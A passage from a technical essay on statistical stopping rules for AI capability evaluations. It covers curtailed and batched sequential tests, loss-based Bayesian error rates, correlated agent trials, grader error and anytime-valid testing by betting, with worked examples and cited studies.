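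The same check improves a truncated SPRT. Suppose the maximum is 65 items, and after 60 items the model has 33 right and 27 wrong. The lead of 6 is too small to reach Wald's limit, but wrong answers on all five remaining items would not erase it, so the evaluator can stop and declare "above".

*Stochastic curtailment* also stops when a change of verdict is possible but unlikely. Suppose a model has 20 right answers after 30 items of the fixed test. It needs 13 more from the remaining 35 to pass, so certain curtailment would continue for at least 13 more items. The model's estimated success rate is 67%, but a cautious evaluator might instead assume about 53%, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the model would miss the pass mark about 2% of the time. An evaluator who accepts up to a 5% chance of a changed verdict can stop the test here.

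This calculation does not by itself limit the false "above" rate, because it relies on a success rate estimated from the same answers. In a stricter version that does, the evaluator stops for "above" only if a model at the low point would still finish "above" with a probability of at least gamma. At least a share gamma of those early "above" verdicts would have survived the full test, so the false "above" rate cannot exceed alpha/gamma. With alpha at 5% and gamma at 95%, the limit is 5.3%. In the example, a model at 40% would reach the pass mark from there only about 70% of the time, so the evaluator would continue testing under this version.

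*An Adaptation of Stochastic Curtailment to Truncate Wald’s SPRT* (Finkelman, 2003) first applied stochastic curtailment to a truncated SPRT and reported much shorter tests with a slight loss of accuracy. *On Using Stochastic Curtailment to Shorten the SPRT in Sequential Mastery Testing* (Finkelman, 2008) again found shorter tests without a substantial rise in errors.

The saving depends heavily on the items. Wouda and Eggen (2009), in *Computerized Classification Testing in More Than Two Categories Using Stochastic Curtailment*, replicated the 2003 simulation with an artificial bank of 300 items. Difficulties were spread evenly from −4 to 4, discriminations were between 0.5 and 1.5, and no test could exceed 50 items. Stochastic curtailment saved between 6.9 and 13.1 items without changing the share of correct verdicts. The saving was largest near the cut.

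Wouda and Eggen then used the real bank of 250 mathematics items from Eggen's simulations, with a maximum of 40 items. The saving fell to 0.42 items, with 95.05% correct verdicts under both rules. They suspected that the real bank had too many highly discriminating items near the cut. Such items let the SPRT finish well before the maximum, so curtailment can save few items. When they removed the most discriminating items, the saving rose to 2.7 items, again with no loss of accuracy. Stochastic curtailment is therefore of little use to an evaluator with a strong calibrated bank. It is more useful when the items are weak and the maximum is low, as with a small set of uncalibrated agent tasks.

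With two cuts and the full real bank, the tests were 0.4 to 1.2 items shorter, depending on how the computer selected items, but this time accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

### Testing in batches

A *group-sequential* test checks the results after each batch instead of after each item. Medical researchers use them because they cannot convene a review for every patient. For AI models, the main reason is to save time, since an evaluator can run many trials in parallel.

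The SPRT remains valid when the evaluator checks the results less often, because the bounds on its error rates depend only on the size of the likelihood ratio when the test stops. The evaluator can therefore keep Wald's limits and apply them only at the end of each batch. The ratio will usually overshoot the limit by more, which makes errors rarer and the test longer. Rules based on ordinary significance tests need limits designed for the planned number of checks, such as McPherson's 1.07% significance level for ten checks.

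The table shows the trade-off for a model at 60%, with the gap from 40% to 60%. It assumes each trial of an agent task takes two hours and costs $10, the middle of Bhardwaj's range for complex runs.

| Batch size | Average trials | Average batches | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 | 74 hours | $370 |
| 10 | 44 | 4.4 | 9 hours | $440 |
| 20 | 51 | 2.6 | 5 hours | $510 |
| 65 (fixed test) | 65 | 1 | 2 hours | $650 |

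Testing in batches of ten instead of single trials adds $70 and saves 65 hours. Running the full fixed test instead adds another $210 and saves seven more hours. A few batches would be the sensible choice for most evaluators. Time also matters if a specialist has to mark the answers, because they may be free only on certain days.

Real trials vary in duration, and a batch takes as long as its slowest trial. The evaluator could avoid waiting for whole batches by keeping ten trials running and starting a new one whenever one finishes. If results were counted as they arrived, the first ones would come from the quickest trials, which may be the easy successes or the early failures. Counting results in the order the trials started avoids this bias, but the evaluator must sometimes wait for a slow trial.

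### The rules side by side

When a stopping rule needs a chance of success for each item, testers can take it from a calibrated item bank. Alternatively, they can draw items at random from a pool and use the pool's overall success rate for every item.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Where it is shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT with a maximum and a forced verdict | Known chances of success at the low and high points | Errors near alpha and beta only if the maximum is well above the fixed test's length | Models at or just outside the ends of the gap |
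| SPRT with "undecided" | The same | The maximum cannot raise either error rate | The same models, though some get no verdict |
| Interval that excludes the cut | A calibrated bank | No fixed error rate, because of the repeated checks | Models far from the cut |
| Sequential interval estimation | A calibrated bank and a fairly long test | Both error rates, approximately | No model in particular, but it also yields a score of known precision |
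| Generalized likelihood ratio | Known chances of success at every ability, and limits set by simulation | The simulated error rates, within the maximum length | Models far outside the gap |
| Certain curtailment | A set maximum and a known final rule | The same verdict as the full test | Models far from the cut |
| Stochastic curtailment | A prediction of the remaining answers | False "above" rate of at most alpha/gamma in the strict version | Models near the cut, with weak items and a low maximum |
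| Group-sequential test | Limits suited to the planned checks | The error rates for that plan | Any model, in hours instead of items, when trials run in parallel |

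## Setting the error rates from the costs of mistakes

Every test described so far starts from a chosen alpha and beta, usually set at 5% each by convention. Thompson advises test designers to choose error rates that reflect the needs of the testing programme, but gives no method for turning those needs into numbers. Bayesian decision theory provides a method that starts from the cost of each mistake, the cost of testing, and the probability before testing that the examinee is above the cut.

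### The loss ratio

Suppose testing has ended and q is the probability, given the answers, that the model exceeds the cut. A false "above" verdict costs 1 unit and a false "below" verdict costs L units, where L now stands for this loss ratio and not for the low point. Declaring "below" has an expected loss of qL, and declaring "above" has an expected loss of 1 − q. "Below" is therefore the better verdict only when qL ≤ 1 − q, or

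q ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the evaluator declares "below" whenever q is at most 50%. The limit is 5% when L = 19 and 1% when L = 99. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure before clearing a model is in effect treating a missed capability as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The prior affects the verdict through q. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the model is above the cut are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so "below" requires

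likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives this limit for tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the results must be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one to justify release.

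The table applies the rule to the 40%–60% example, assuming the model is at either 40% or 60%. It shows how many more wrong answers than right ones there must be at the end of testing for a "below" verdict.

| Loss ratio | Prior probability of "above" 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 99 | 6 | 12 | 17 |

The −5 means that the evaluator would declare "below" even if right answers led by 5.

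### When another item is worth its cost

The loss ratio determines the verdict once testing has ended. To decide when to stop, the evaluator also needs a cost per item. After each answer, they compare the expected loss of giving the best verdict now with the expected loss of continuing to test. The loss of continuing depends on what they would do after the next answer, so they calculate it by backward induction, starting at the last permitted item and working back to the first.

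Take a model that solves either 20% or 80% of tasks, with equal prior probability, and a test of at most three items. An item costs 1 unit, a false "above" verdict 10 and a false "below" verdict 90. The loss ratio is 9, so "below" requires q to be at most 10%. Each right answer multiplies the odds of "above" by 4, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. After three items, the evaluator must decide:

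| Right answers out of 3 | q | Expected loss of "above" | Expected loss of "below" | Better verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.15 | 88.62 | "above" |
| 2 | 80% | 2.00 | 72.00 | "above" |
| 1 | 20% | 8.00 | 18.00 | "above" |
| 0 | 1.5% | 9.85 | 1.38 | "below" |

Now go back one item. If the first two answers were wrong, q is 5.9%, and declaring "below" has an expected loss of 90 × 0.059, or 5.29. The third answer would be right with probability 0.059 × 0.8 + 0.941 × 0.2, or 23.5%. From the table, the loss would then be 8.00, and otherwise it would be 1.38. Testing on therefore has an expected loss of

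1 + 0.235 × 8.00 + 0.765 × 1.38 = 3.94

This is less than 5.29, so the evaluator gives the third item. The same calculation for every earlier position gives the whole plan:

| Answers so far | q | Loss of deciding now | Loss of testing on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right | 94.1% | 0.59 | 1.59 | declare "above" |
| One right, one wrong | 50% | 5.00 | 6.00 | declare "above" |
| Two wrong | 5.9% | 5.29 | 3.94 | test on |
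| One right | 80% | 2.00 | 3.00 | declare "above" |
| One wrong | 20% | 8.00 | 5.28 | test on |
| None | 50% | 5.00 | 4.64 | test on |

The evaluator declares "above" at the first success and "below" only after three failures. A model with an 80% success rate gets a false "below" verdict in 0.8% of tests (0.2³), while a model with a 20% success rate gets a false "above" verdict in 48.8% (1 − 0.8³). No other three-item test has a lower expected loss at these costs, although few people would choose an alpha of 49%. Allowing a fourth item would reduce the expected loss only from 4.64 to 4.50.

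QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem*, an economics lecture, solves this kind of problem for a test with no maximum length. The limits on q are then the same after every answer, because the number of items still available never changes. The best rule is therefore Wald's test, with limits that depend on the losses, the prior and the cost per item. In the lecture's example, each mistake carries a loss of 25, each observation has a cost of 1.25, and the test takes 3.3 observations on average. Doubling the cost per observation reduces this average to 1.5, and above a cost of about 4.2 testing is not worthwhile. Doubling only the loss from a false "below" verdict lowers the rate of that mistake from 9.5% to 3.5%, but raises the false "above" rate from 17.6% to 21.4%.

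### A certification test built on losses

*Using Bayesian Decision Theory to Design a Computerized Mastery Test* (Lewis and Sheehan, 1990) applied this approach to pass-or-fail testing. *Computerized mastery testing system* (Lewis, Sheehan and colleagues, 1991), a patent for the Educational Testing Service, describes its use in a professional certification examination. The existing paper test had 60 items, and about 70% of candidates passed.

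From a pool of 110 items, the designers built sets of ten, called testlets, with the same mix of content and similar difficulty. They kept the six that were most alike. A candidate near the pass mark had almost the same chance of any given score on each testlet, so the computer could give the testlets in random order and count right answers. Each candidate took two to six testlets.

The designers set the cost of a testlet at 1, the loss from failing a competent candidate at 20 and the loss from passing an incompetent one at 40. The loss ratio is then one half, and a candidate who takes all six testlets passes only if the probability of competence is at least two thirds. Backward induction gave these cut scores:

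| Items taken | Fail with at most | Pass with at least | Pass mark if both losses were 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| 30 | 17 | 22 | 21 |
| 40 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| 50 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| 60 | 38 | 39 | 38 |

Doubling the loss from a false pass raised the pass mark by one correct answer at every stage. The designers then simulated 4,100 candidates and weighted the results to match the real distribution of ability. The fixed test in the table used all 60 items and the same losses.

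| Loss from a false pass / false fail | Average items | Incompetent candidates who passed | Competent candidates who failed | Fixed test: incompetent who passed | Fixed test: competent who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 25.2 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 6.2% |
| 40 / 20 | 27.7 | 8.6% | 11.8% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 100 / 20 | 30.2 | 5.6% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 13.4% |

The sequential tests used about half as many items but failed more of the competent candidates. With the two kinds of wrong verdict assigned losses of 40 and 20, the loss from errors was 2.68 units per candidate in the sequential test and 2.40 in the fixed one. The sequential test saved 3.23 units of testing and added only 0.28 units of loss from errors, so it was clearly better by the designers' figures.

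The designers based the ratio of the two losses on harm, judging a false pass to be twice as serious as a false fail. They set the overall scale by trying values from 2 to 100 for the false-fail loss, and chose 20 because the simulated test lengths and error rates looked acceptable. They also used a prior of 50%, although they expected about 70% of candidates to be competent.

### The rules of Vos and Rudner

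Lewis and Sheehan's calculation assumes every candidate has one of two ability levels. Vos (2000), in *A Bayesian Procedure in the Context of Sequential Mastery Testing*, instead allows any success rate and initially treats all rates as equally likely. After s right answers to n items, the next answer is right with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2), so the backward calculation needs only the number of right answers at each stage.

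Vos simulated 1,000 students with a cut at 60%, a maximum of 50 items, and a loss for either mistake set at 100 times the loss for giving one item. The Bayesian test took 11.2 items on average, compared with 17.4 for an SPRT with 10% error rates. It was also slightly less accurate: its verdicts had a correlation of 0.69 with true status, compared with 0.72 for the SPRT. Vos estimated that the SPRT would need 13.2 items to match the Bayesian test's accuracy, a saving of only two items. Even that saving is doubtful, because the correlation for a fixed-length test fell from 0.79 with 25 items to 0.72 with 50, although the longer test contained all the items of the shorter one. This unexplained drop is larger than the difference in correlation between the two sequential tests.

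Vos also points out a weakness in these losses, which are the same for a misclassified student just below the cut as for one far below it. *Applications of Bayesian Decision Theory to Sequential Mastery Testing* (1999) also considers losses that change linearly with the student's level. For a dangerous capability, a loss that grows with distance from the cut is probably closer to the actual harm. A loss that jumps at the cut better describes a developer's costs when a policy requires safeguards for models above the cut.

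Rudner (2009), in *Scoring and Classifying Examinees Using Measurement Decision Theory*, classifies examinees without an ability scale. The method needs only the share of examinees who are masters (above the cut) and, for each item, the shares of masters and non-masters who answer it correctly. In Rudner's example, masters have 60%, 80% and 60% chances of answering three items correctly, and non-masters have 30%, 60% and 50% chances. The probability of getting the first two items right and the third wrong is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.192 for a master and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.090 for a non-master.

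Suppose an examinee's answers are about twice as likely to come from a master as from a non-master. Only 20% of examinees are masters, so the probability that this one is a master is 35%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, passing requires a probability above 50%, and the examinee fails. If failing a master is twice as bad as passing a non-master, the threshold drops to 33%, and the examinee passes.

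Rudner also simulated a sequential version with four levels, items from a national mathematics assessment, and nominal error rates of 5%. With a maximum of 15 items, 75% of examinees received a verdict, and 88% of those verdicts were correct. With a maximum of 100, almost all examinees received one, after 13 items on average, but only 85% of verdicts were correct. The method treats everyone within a level as identical, so it probably overstates the certainty of verdicts on examinees near a cut. Calibration needs only a small pilot sample, but an evaluator of AI models would still need some models already known to be above the cut and others known to be below it.

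### What a lower beta adds to the test

An evaluator can also keep the SPRT and change one error rate. In the 40%–60% example, suppose alpha stays at 5% and beta falls from 5% to 0.1%. An "above" verdict still requires right answers to lead by 8, but a "below" verdict now requires wrong answers to lead by 17 instead of 8.

| True success rate | Items, beta 5% | Items, beta 0.1% | "Above" verdicts, beta 5% | "Above" verdicts, beta 0.1% |
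|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 28 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37 | 80 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 64 | 136 | 50% | 68% |
| 60% | 37 | 40 | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 13 | 13 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The extra protection against missing a capable model adds 43 items to the test for a model at 40% and only 3 for a model at 60%. Testing therefore takes about twice as many items if most models lack the capability, and hardly any more if most have it. Lowering both error rates to 0.1% would take 90 items for either model.

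If false alarms do little harm, the evaluator can shorten the test by raising alpha. With alpha at 20% and beta at 0.1%, the test takes 64 items on average for a model at 40% and 20 for a model at 60%.

### Contested priors and losses

Critics can object that nobody knows the right inputs for catastrophic outcomes. Kaur describes the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms as contested and largely unmeasured, and estimates of the losses can differ by factors of thousands. A low prior can also remove the need for evidence. With a loss ratio of 100 and a prior of 0.5%, "below" is the better verdict before the model has answered any items. A developer that chooses its own prior therefore has a reason to choose a low one. Limits on alpha and beta apply regardless of the prior.

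But fixed error rates still imply these judgements. QuantEcon explains that Wald and Wolfowitz proved their optimality theorem by showing that every SPRT is the best rule for some set of losses and some cost per item. For the 40%–60% test with 5% error rates and an even prior, the implied loss from a wrong verdict is about 330 to 470 times the cost of an item. At $10 per item, that is $3,300 to $4,700, far too little for a missed catastrophic capability. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $300 per task, the same error rates would imply a loss of roughly $100,000 to $140,000, even though a mistake would do the same harm.

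With beta at 0.1%, the implied loss from a false "below" verdict rises to about 10,000 to 15,000 times the cost of an item. These figures all depend on the even prior. A lower prior would imply a larger loss for the same limits, so we cannot infer what an evaluator believes from the error rates alone.

Other design choices can involve a similar unstated judgement. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop, the package described in *Knowing When to Stop*, multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, to be more cautious. Pilditch explains why missing a rare success matters, but does not derive the factor of five from any stated losses.

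Test length grows with the logarithm of the loss, so disagreement about the size of the losses affects it less than one might expect. Suppose a trial costs $10 and a false "above" verdict costs about $4,500. If a false "below" verdict costs $1 billion, the best test takes about 180 items for a model at 40%, compared with 80 when beta is 0.1%. Raising the loss to $10 billion adds about 27 items. At that loss, beta is below one in a million, and a poor choice of tasks or prompts is a far more likely reason for missing the capability.

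An evaluator can therefore use a range of plausible losses and priors to choose beta, publish the reasoning, and then hold the test to that error rate. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) supports combining the two approaches. It finds that, in experiments comparing two versions of a product, limits on a likelihood ratio averaged over a prior are close to optimal for many kinds of cost and also control the false positive rate.

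### How often a verdict is wrong

The chance that a particular verdict is wrong depends on the proportion of examinees above the cut as well as on the error rates, so it can differ considerably from the error rate itself. With losses of 40 and 20, the certification test failed 11.8% of competent candidates, but 23% of the candidates it failed were competent. It passed 8.6% of incompetent candidates, but only 4% of the candidates it passed were incompetent.

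Statisticians sometimes use the same symbol for both quantities. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), a study of factory approvals, uses alpha for the highest acceptable probability, given the measurements, that an approved process is below the threshold. Schultzberg and Frånberg warn that the shared symbol keeps causing confusion.

Rudner likewise applies Wald's limits to the probabilities of mastery given the answers, instead of to the likelihood ratio. If 20% of examinees are masters, the limits for 5% error rates let the test fail an examinee once the answers are 4.75 times as probable for a non-master as for a master. At most 5% of the examinees who fail would then be masters, but up to 21% of masters could fail.

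If a share s of the tested models is at the high point and the rest are at the low point, the share of "below" verdicts that are wrong is

s × beta / (s × beta + (1 − s) × (1 − alpha))

With alpha at 5%, this gives:

| Share of tested models above the cut | Wrong "below" verdicts, beta 5% | Wrong "below" verdicts, beta 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 32% | 0.9% |

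The reliability of a "below" verdict depends on how common the capability is, so it changes when an evaluator applies the same test to successive generations of models. While few models have the capability, almost every "below" verdict is correct, even with beta at 5%. Once nine in ten have it, about a third of "below" verdicts are wrong with the same error rates. To keep these verdicts equally reliable, the evaluator has to lower beta as models improve.

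## Guarantees that hold without a model of the items

Lowering beta makes "below" verdicts more reliable only if the likelihood ratio measures the evidence correctly. Wald's limits assume that each trial's chance of success at the low and high points is the one the test uses, that earlier results do not change this chance, and that every trial is graded correctly. AI evaluations often break these assumptions, and the real error rates can then be many times the stated ones.

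### Ten trials on one task

Suppose an evaluator has 30 agent tasks, runs each one ten times and counts 300 trials. Trials on the same task tend to agree, because some tasks are easier for the model than others. The *within-task correlation*, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than chance variation between trials of the same task. It is 0 if the model has the same chance of solving every task, and 1 if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

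Survey statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. As *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) puts it, n tasks with m trials each carry about as much information as

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are worth 300/5.5, or about 55. Running more trials hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed n/ρ, which is 60 here. One trial on each task would already have been worth 30.

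A likelihood ratio that treats the 300 trials as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence. If the test compares success rates of 40% and 60%, and the model succeeds in 170 of the 300 trials, successes lead failures by 40 and the ratio is 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. With the same success rate in 55 independent trials, the lead is about 7.3 and the ratio is 19, which only just reaches Wald's limit for 5% errors. A model whose true rate is 50% would get a lead of 40 or more in about 1 in 6 of these 300-trial tests, compared with about 1 in 100 if the trials were independent.

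Stopping early makes the problem worse if the evaluator finishes all ten trials on one task before starting the next. Wald's test returns "above" at a lead of 8, which a single easy task can produce. If success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a common choice for rates, a model with an average success rate of 40% gets a false "above" verdict on the first task in 18.5% of tests. If trials were independent, only 3.8% of tests would give a false "above" verdict at any point.

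A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. The 300 trials would be worth 80 independent ones at a correlation of 0.30 and 38 at 0.77. On the hardest GAIA tasks, repeated trials were worth less for GPT-5, which solved 44.2% of the tasks and had a correlation of 0.63, than for GPT-4o, which solved 6.6% and had a correlation of 0.30.

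For a fixed number of trials, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using as many tasks as possible. In their example, spreading 400 trials over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. However, they also give a standard error formula that treats all trials as independent. With ten trials per task and a correlation of 0.5 between trials on the same task, that formula understates the standard error by a factor of 2.3.

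This applies when the 30 tasks are a sample from a larger set. If the evaluator only wants to know the model's average success rate on these 30 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. Ten trials on each task then provide about as much evidence as 600 trials on randomly drawn tasks. The evaluator has to say which set of tasks the verdict covers before calculating how much evidence the trials provide.

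Different tasks can also be related, for example because they come from the same code repository or follow the same template. The same formula applies, with repositories in place of tasks. If 300 tasks come from 30 repositories, ten from each, and results within a repository have a correlation of only 0.1, the tasks give about as much information as 158 unrelated ones.

### Item parameters from older models

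A test that uses a calibrated bank also assumes that the item parameters hold for the new model. In the earlier example, with a cut at 0, a gap from −0.5 to 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5, the test stops when the counts of right and wrong answers differ by 4. It wrongly classifies a model at −0.5 as above the cut 4.7% of the time. That error rate rises to 18% if the true discrimination is only half the estimate, and to 50% if the items have become half a unit easier, perhaps because newer models trained on similar tasks.

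Errors of this size are plausible when the calibration data come from few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that if an item divides the calibration models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calibrated items on nine reference models, hid a tenth of the responses and tried to predict them. In three of four categories, a statistical model with only a difficulty parameter for each item predicted better than those with more parameters. Many of the discrimination estimates had reached the limits that the researchers set.

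Selecting items by discrimination can also distort a simple count of correct answers. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), subsets chosen this way overstated accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, by 10 to 18 percentage points for models outside the calibration group. An evaluator who applied a 60% threshold to such a subset could pass a model that scores 50% or less on the full benchmark.

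### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose an automatic grader accepts 95% of correct repairs and 20% of incorrect ones. If a model's true success rate is 40%, the grader accepts 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20%, or 50%, of its repairs. Wald's test between 40% and 60% then returns "above" in half of runs. Stricter error rates lengthen the test but do not change that result.

Asking the same grader again adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge 250 answers ten times each under three prompts. In the more balanced of the two answer sets, which had 150 answers, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A standard statistical model that treated the ratings as independent gave 95% intervals for how often each grader accepted wrong answers. In all 42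 combinations of grader, prompt and answer set, the interval did not contain the value computed from human labels.

The evaluator can instead measure the grader's errors and move the cut. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a decision about whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. People mark a small sample of responses, which shows how often the grader flags bad responses (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). The threshold for the grader's marks is then

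FPR + (TPR − FPR) × original threshold

The test also subtracts a margin from the threshold for the grader's marks, to allow for uncertainty in both rates and in the marks. Suppose the threshold is a 25% failure rate, the permitted error is 5%, and the evaluator has 100 human marks and 10,000 from the grader, the sizes Feng and colleagues used in their simulations. If the grader flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones, the threshold for its marks is 30%. The margin lowers this to about 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%.

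With the 100 human marks alone, the model would pass at an observed failure rate of up to 17.9%, so the 10,000 extra marks help very little. A model with a true failure rate of 15% passes about 80% of the time with or without them. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the pass mark would correspond to a failure rate of 24.1%, and this model would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". The evaluator could narrow it with more human marks but not with more grader marks.

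In the experiments, the method beat using human marks alone only when the grader was good enough. Methods that use the grader's marks as predictions and correct them with human marks usually did better than this method, but did not close the oracle gap either. The limit on false certification is approximate, because the theorem includes an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of marks. The test has a fixed length, so an evaluator cannot repeat it after each new batch and keep the same error rate.

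### Testing by betting

*Testing by betting* solves the problem of repeated checks without a model of the items. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against a hypothesis, here that the AI model's success rate is at most 50%. Before each trial, the evaluator stakes 20% of the current wealth on a success. A success multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a failure multiplies it by 0.8.

If the true rate is exactly 50%, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the evaluator loses on average. Either way, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever stopping rule the evaluator uses. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the rate is above 50%.

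*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and a share c of tests get that far. Those tests contribute at least 20c to the average wealth, and the others contribute at least zero. The average is at most 1, so c is at most 1/20. A test that declares "above" at a wealth of 20 therefore has an error rate of at most 5%. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) compares this to a gambler's small chance of winning a casino's entire capital.

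The evaluator can check the wealth after every trial, stop when the budget runs out, or get more funding and continue after a disappointing result. The limit still holds because it applies to the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20.

The tasks can differ in difficulty in any way. The bet only requires that a model with an overall success rate of 50% or less has at most a 50% chance of success on the next trial, whatever has happened so far. Drawing each task at random from the whole pool, with replacement, ensures this. Repeating a task that the model has just solved can violate this condition, so betting alone does not fix the problem of repeated trials.

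An evaluator who wants ten trials per task can instead make one bet per task, on the share x of its trials that succeed. The multiplier is 1 + 0.4(x − 0.5), which gives 1.2 for ten successes, 1.08 for seven and 0.8 for none. The bet is fair however the trials within a task are correlated.

The likelihood ratio is a special case of such a bet. The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 equal 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so the wealth is the likelihood ratio between a 60% model and a 50% one. The multipliers 1.5 and 1/1.5, from the test between 40% and 60%, are also a fair bet against 40%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) notes that Wald's test relied on this property, although Wald did not present it that way.

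Other hypotheses cover many possibilities, and no single bet works against all of them. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes the general solution, an e-process, using simultaneous betting games on the same data. Each game bets against one possibility, and the e-process is the smallest wealth across the games. It reaches 20 only when every possibility has become implausible.

### The price of the stronger claim

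If the true rate is 60%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or 0.020, per item. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, which is 3.0, so the test takes about 150 items. Wald's test takes 37 items to tell 60% from 40%.

An "above" verdict from Wald's test only rules out rates of 40% or less, whereas the bet gives a model at exactly 50% an "above" verdict at most 5% of the time. If the low point of Wald's test is raised from 40% to 50%, the test takes about 130 items, almost as many as the bet. The bet takes slightly longer because it never returns a "below" verdict for a 60% model, while Wald's test does so up to about 5% of the time.

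Being free to stop at any time therefore requires very few extra items. An evaluator who bets against "at most 40%" with the multipliers 1.5 and 1/1.5 has the same protection and needs about 37 items for a 60% model. The stronger claim accounts for the other 110 or so items.

The stake also matters. The table gives approximate average lengths for the bet against 50%.

| True success rate | Items with a 20% stake | Best stake | Items with the best stake |
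|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | no steady growth | 10% | 600 |
| 60% | 150 | 20% | 150 |
| 70% | 50 | 40% | 36 |
| 80% | 30 | 60% | 16 |
| 90% | 21 | 80% | 8 |

An evaluator who does not know the true rate can divide the starting wealth equally among several stakes. With four stakes, total wealth reaches 20 times its starting value by the time the best stake has multiplied its share by 80. Reaching that total takes at most 46% more items than using the best stake alone.

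This bet can only lead to an "above" verdict. For a "below" verdict, the evaluator runs a second bet on failures, against the hypothesis that the success rate is at least 50%. With both bets running, at least 90% of tests never reach a verdict if the model's success rate is exactly 50%.

Grader errors change the acceptance rate that the evaluator bets against. If the grader accepts 95% of correct repairs and 20% of incorrect ones, a true rate of 50% produces an acceptance rate of 57.5%, so the evaluator has to bet against 57.5%. For a model with a true rate of 80%, the evaluator then needs about 26 items instead of 16. The guarantee depends on the two grader rates being correct.

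### Scores that allow early stopping

Betting can also estimate a score. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible score and discards a score once the wealth of the bet against it reaches 20. The remaining scores form a 95% confidence interval that is valid no matter when testing stops. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the interval excludes the cut, which would not be safe with an ordinary confidence interval.

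*CELEUS* (2026) uses this method to estimate a score and stops when the interval is 5 percentage points wide. A smaller language model first predicts the result on every item. The program then picks items more often where the prediction seems likely to be wrong, and corrects the estimate for this uneven selection. Bad predictions make the test longer but do not invalidate the interval.

The experiments covered three large benchmarks and six pairs of smaller and larger models. *CELEUS* needed a median of 3,156 to 5,840 marked items, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard betting method with random selection. In a separate simulation, its intervals missed the true score 2.1% of the time, compared with 16.1% for an older method, Cer-Eval. Cer-Eval exceeded its nominal rate of 5% because it used the same data to group the items and to calculate the intervals.

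These savings apply only to marking, because *CELEUS* uses the tested model's outputs on the whole pool to choose which ones to mark. This suits a test in which the model is cheap to run and experts mark slowly, but does not help when each agent run costs $10. The interval also allows for the difference between the pool and the wider population of tasks. With a pool of 500, this allowance keeps the interval 13 points wide even after the evaluator has marked every output.

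Hsu and Shekhar also estimate a score, but they use the records of earlier models to choose which questions to ask. They simulated new models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The intervals narrowed more slowly for simulated models that differed greatly from the earlier ones, but in theory the intervals remain valid. A likelihood ratio based on an item model has no such guarantee when the item model's parameters are wrong.

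No selection rule was best in every simulation, and picking questions at random was often competitive. Evidence builds up slowly if a rule rarely picks certain questions, as Zhou and colleagues found for rarely labelled prompts. Hsu and Shekhar used a program that checks only a grid of possible scores, and they warn that it does not have the full guarantee in general. *CELEUS* used a similar shortcut in its experiments but also describes a version that keeps the guarantee.

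### Looking for a weak spot

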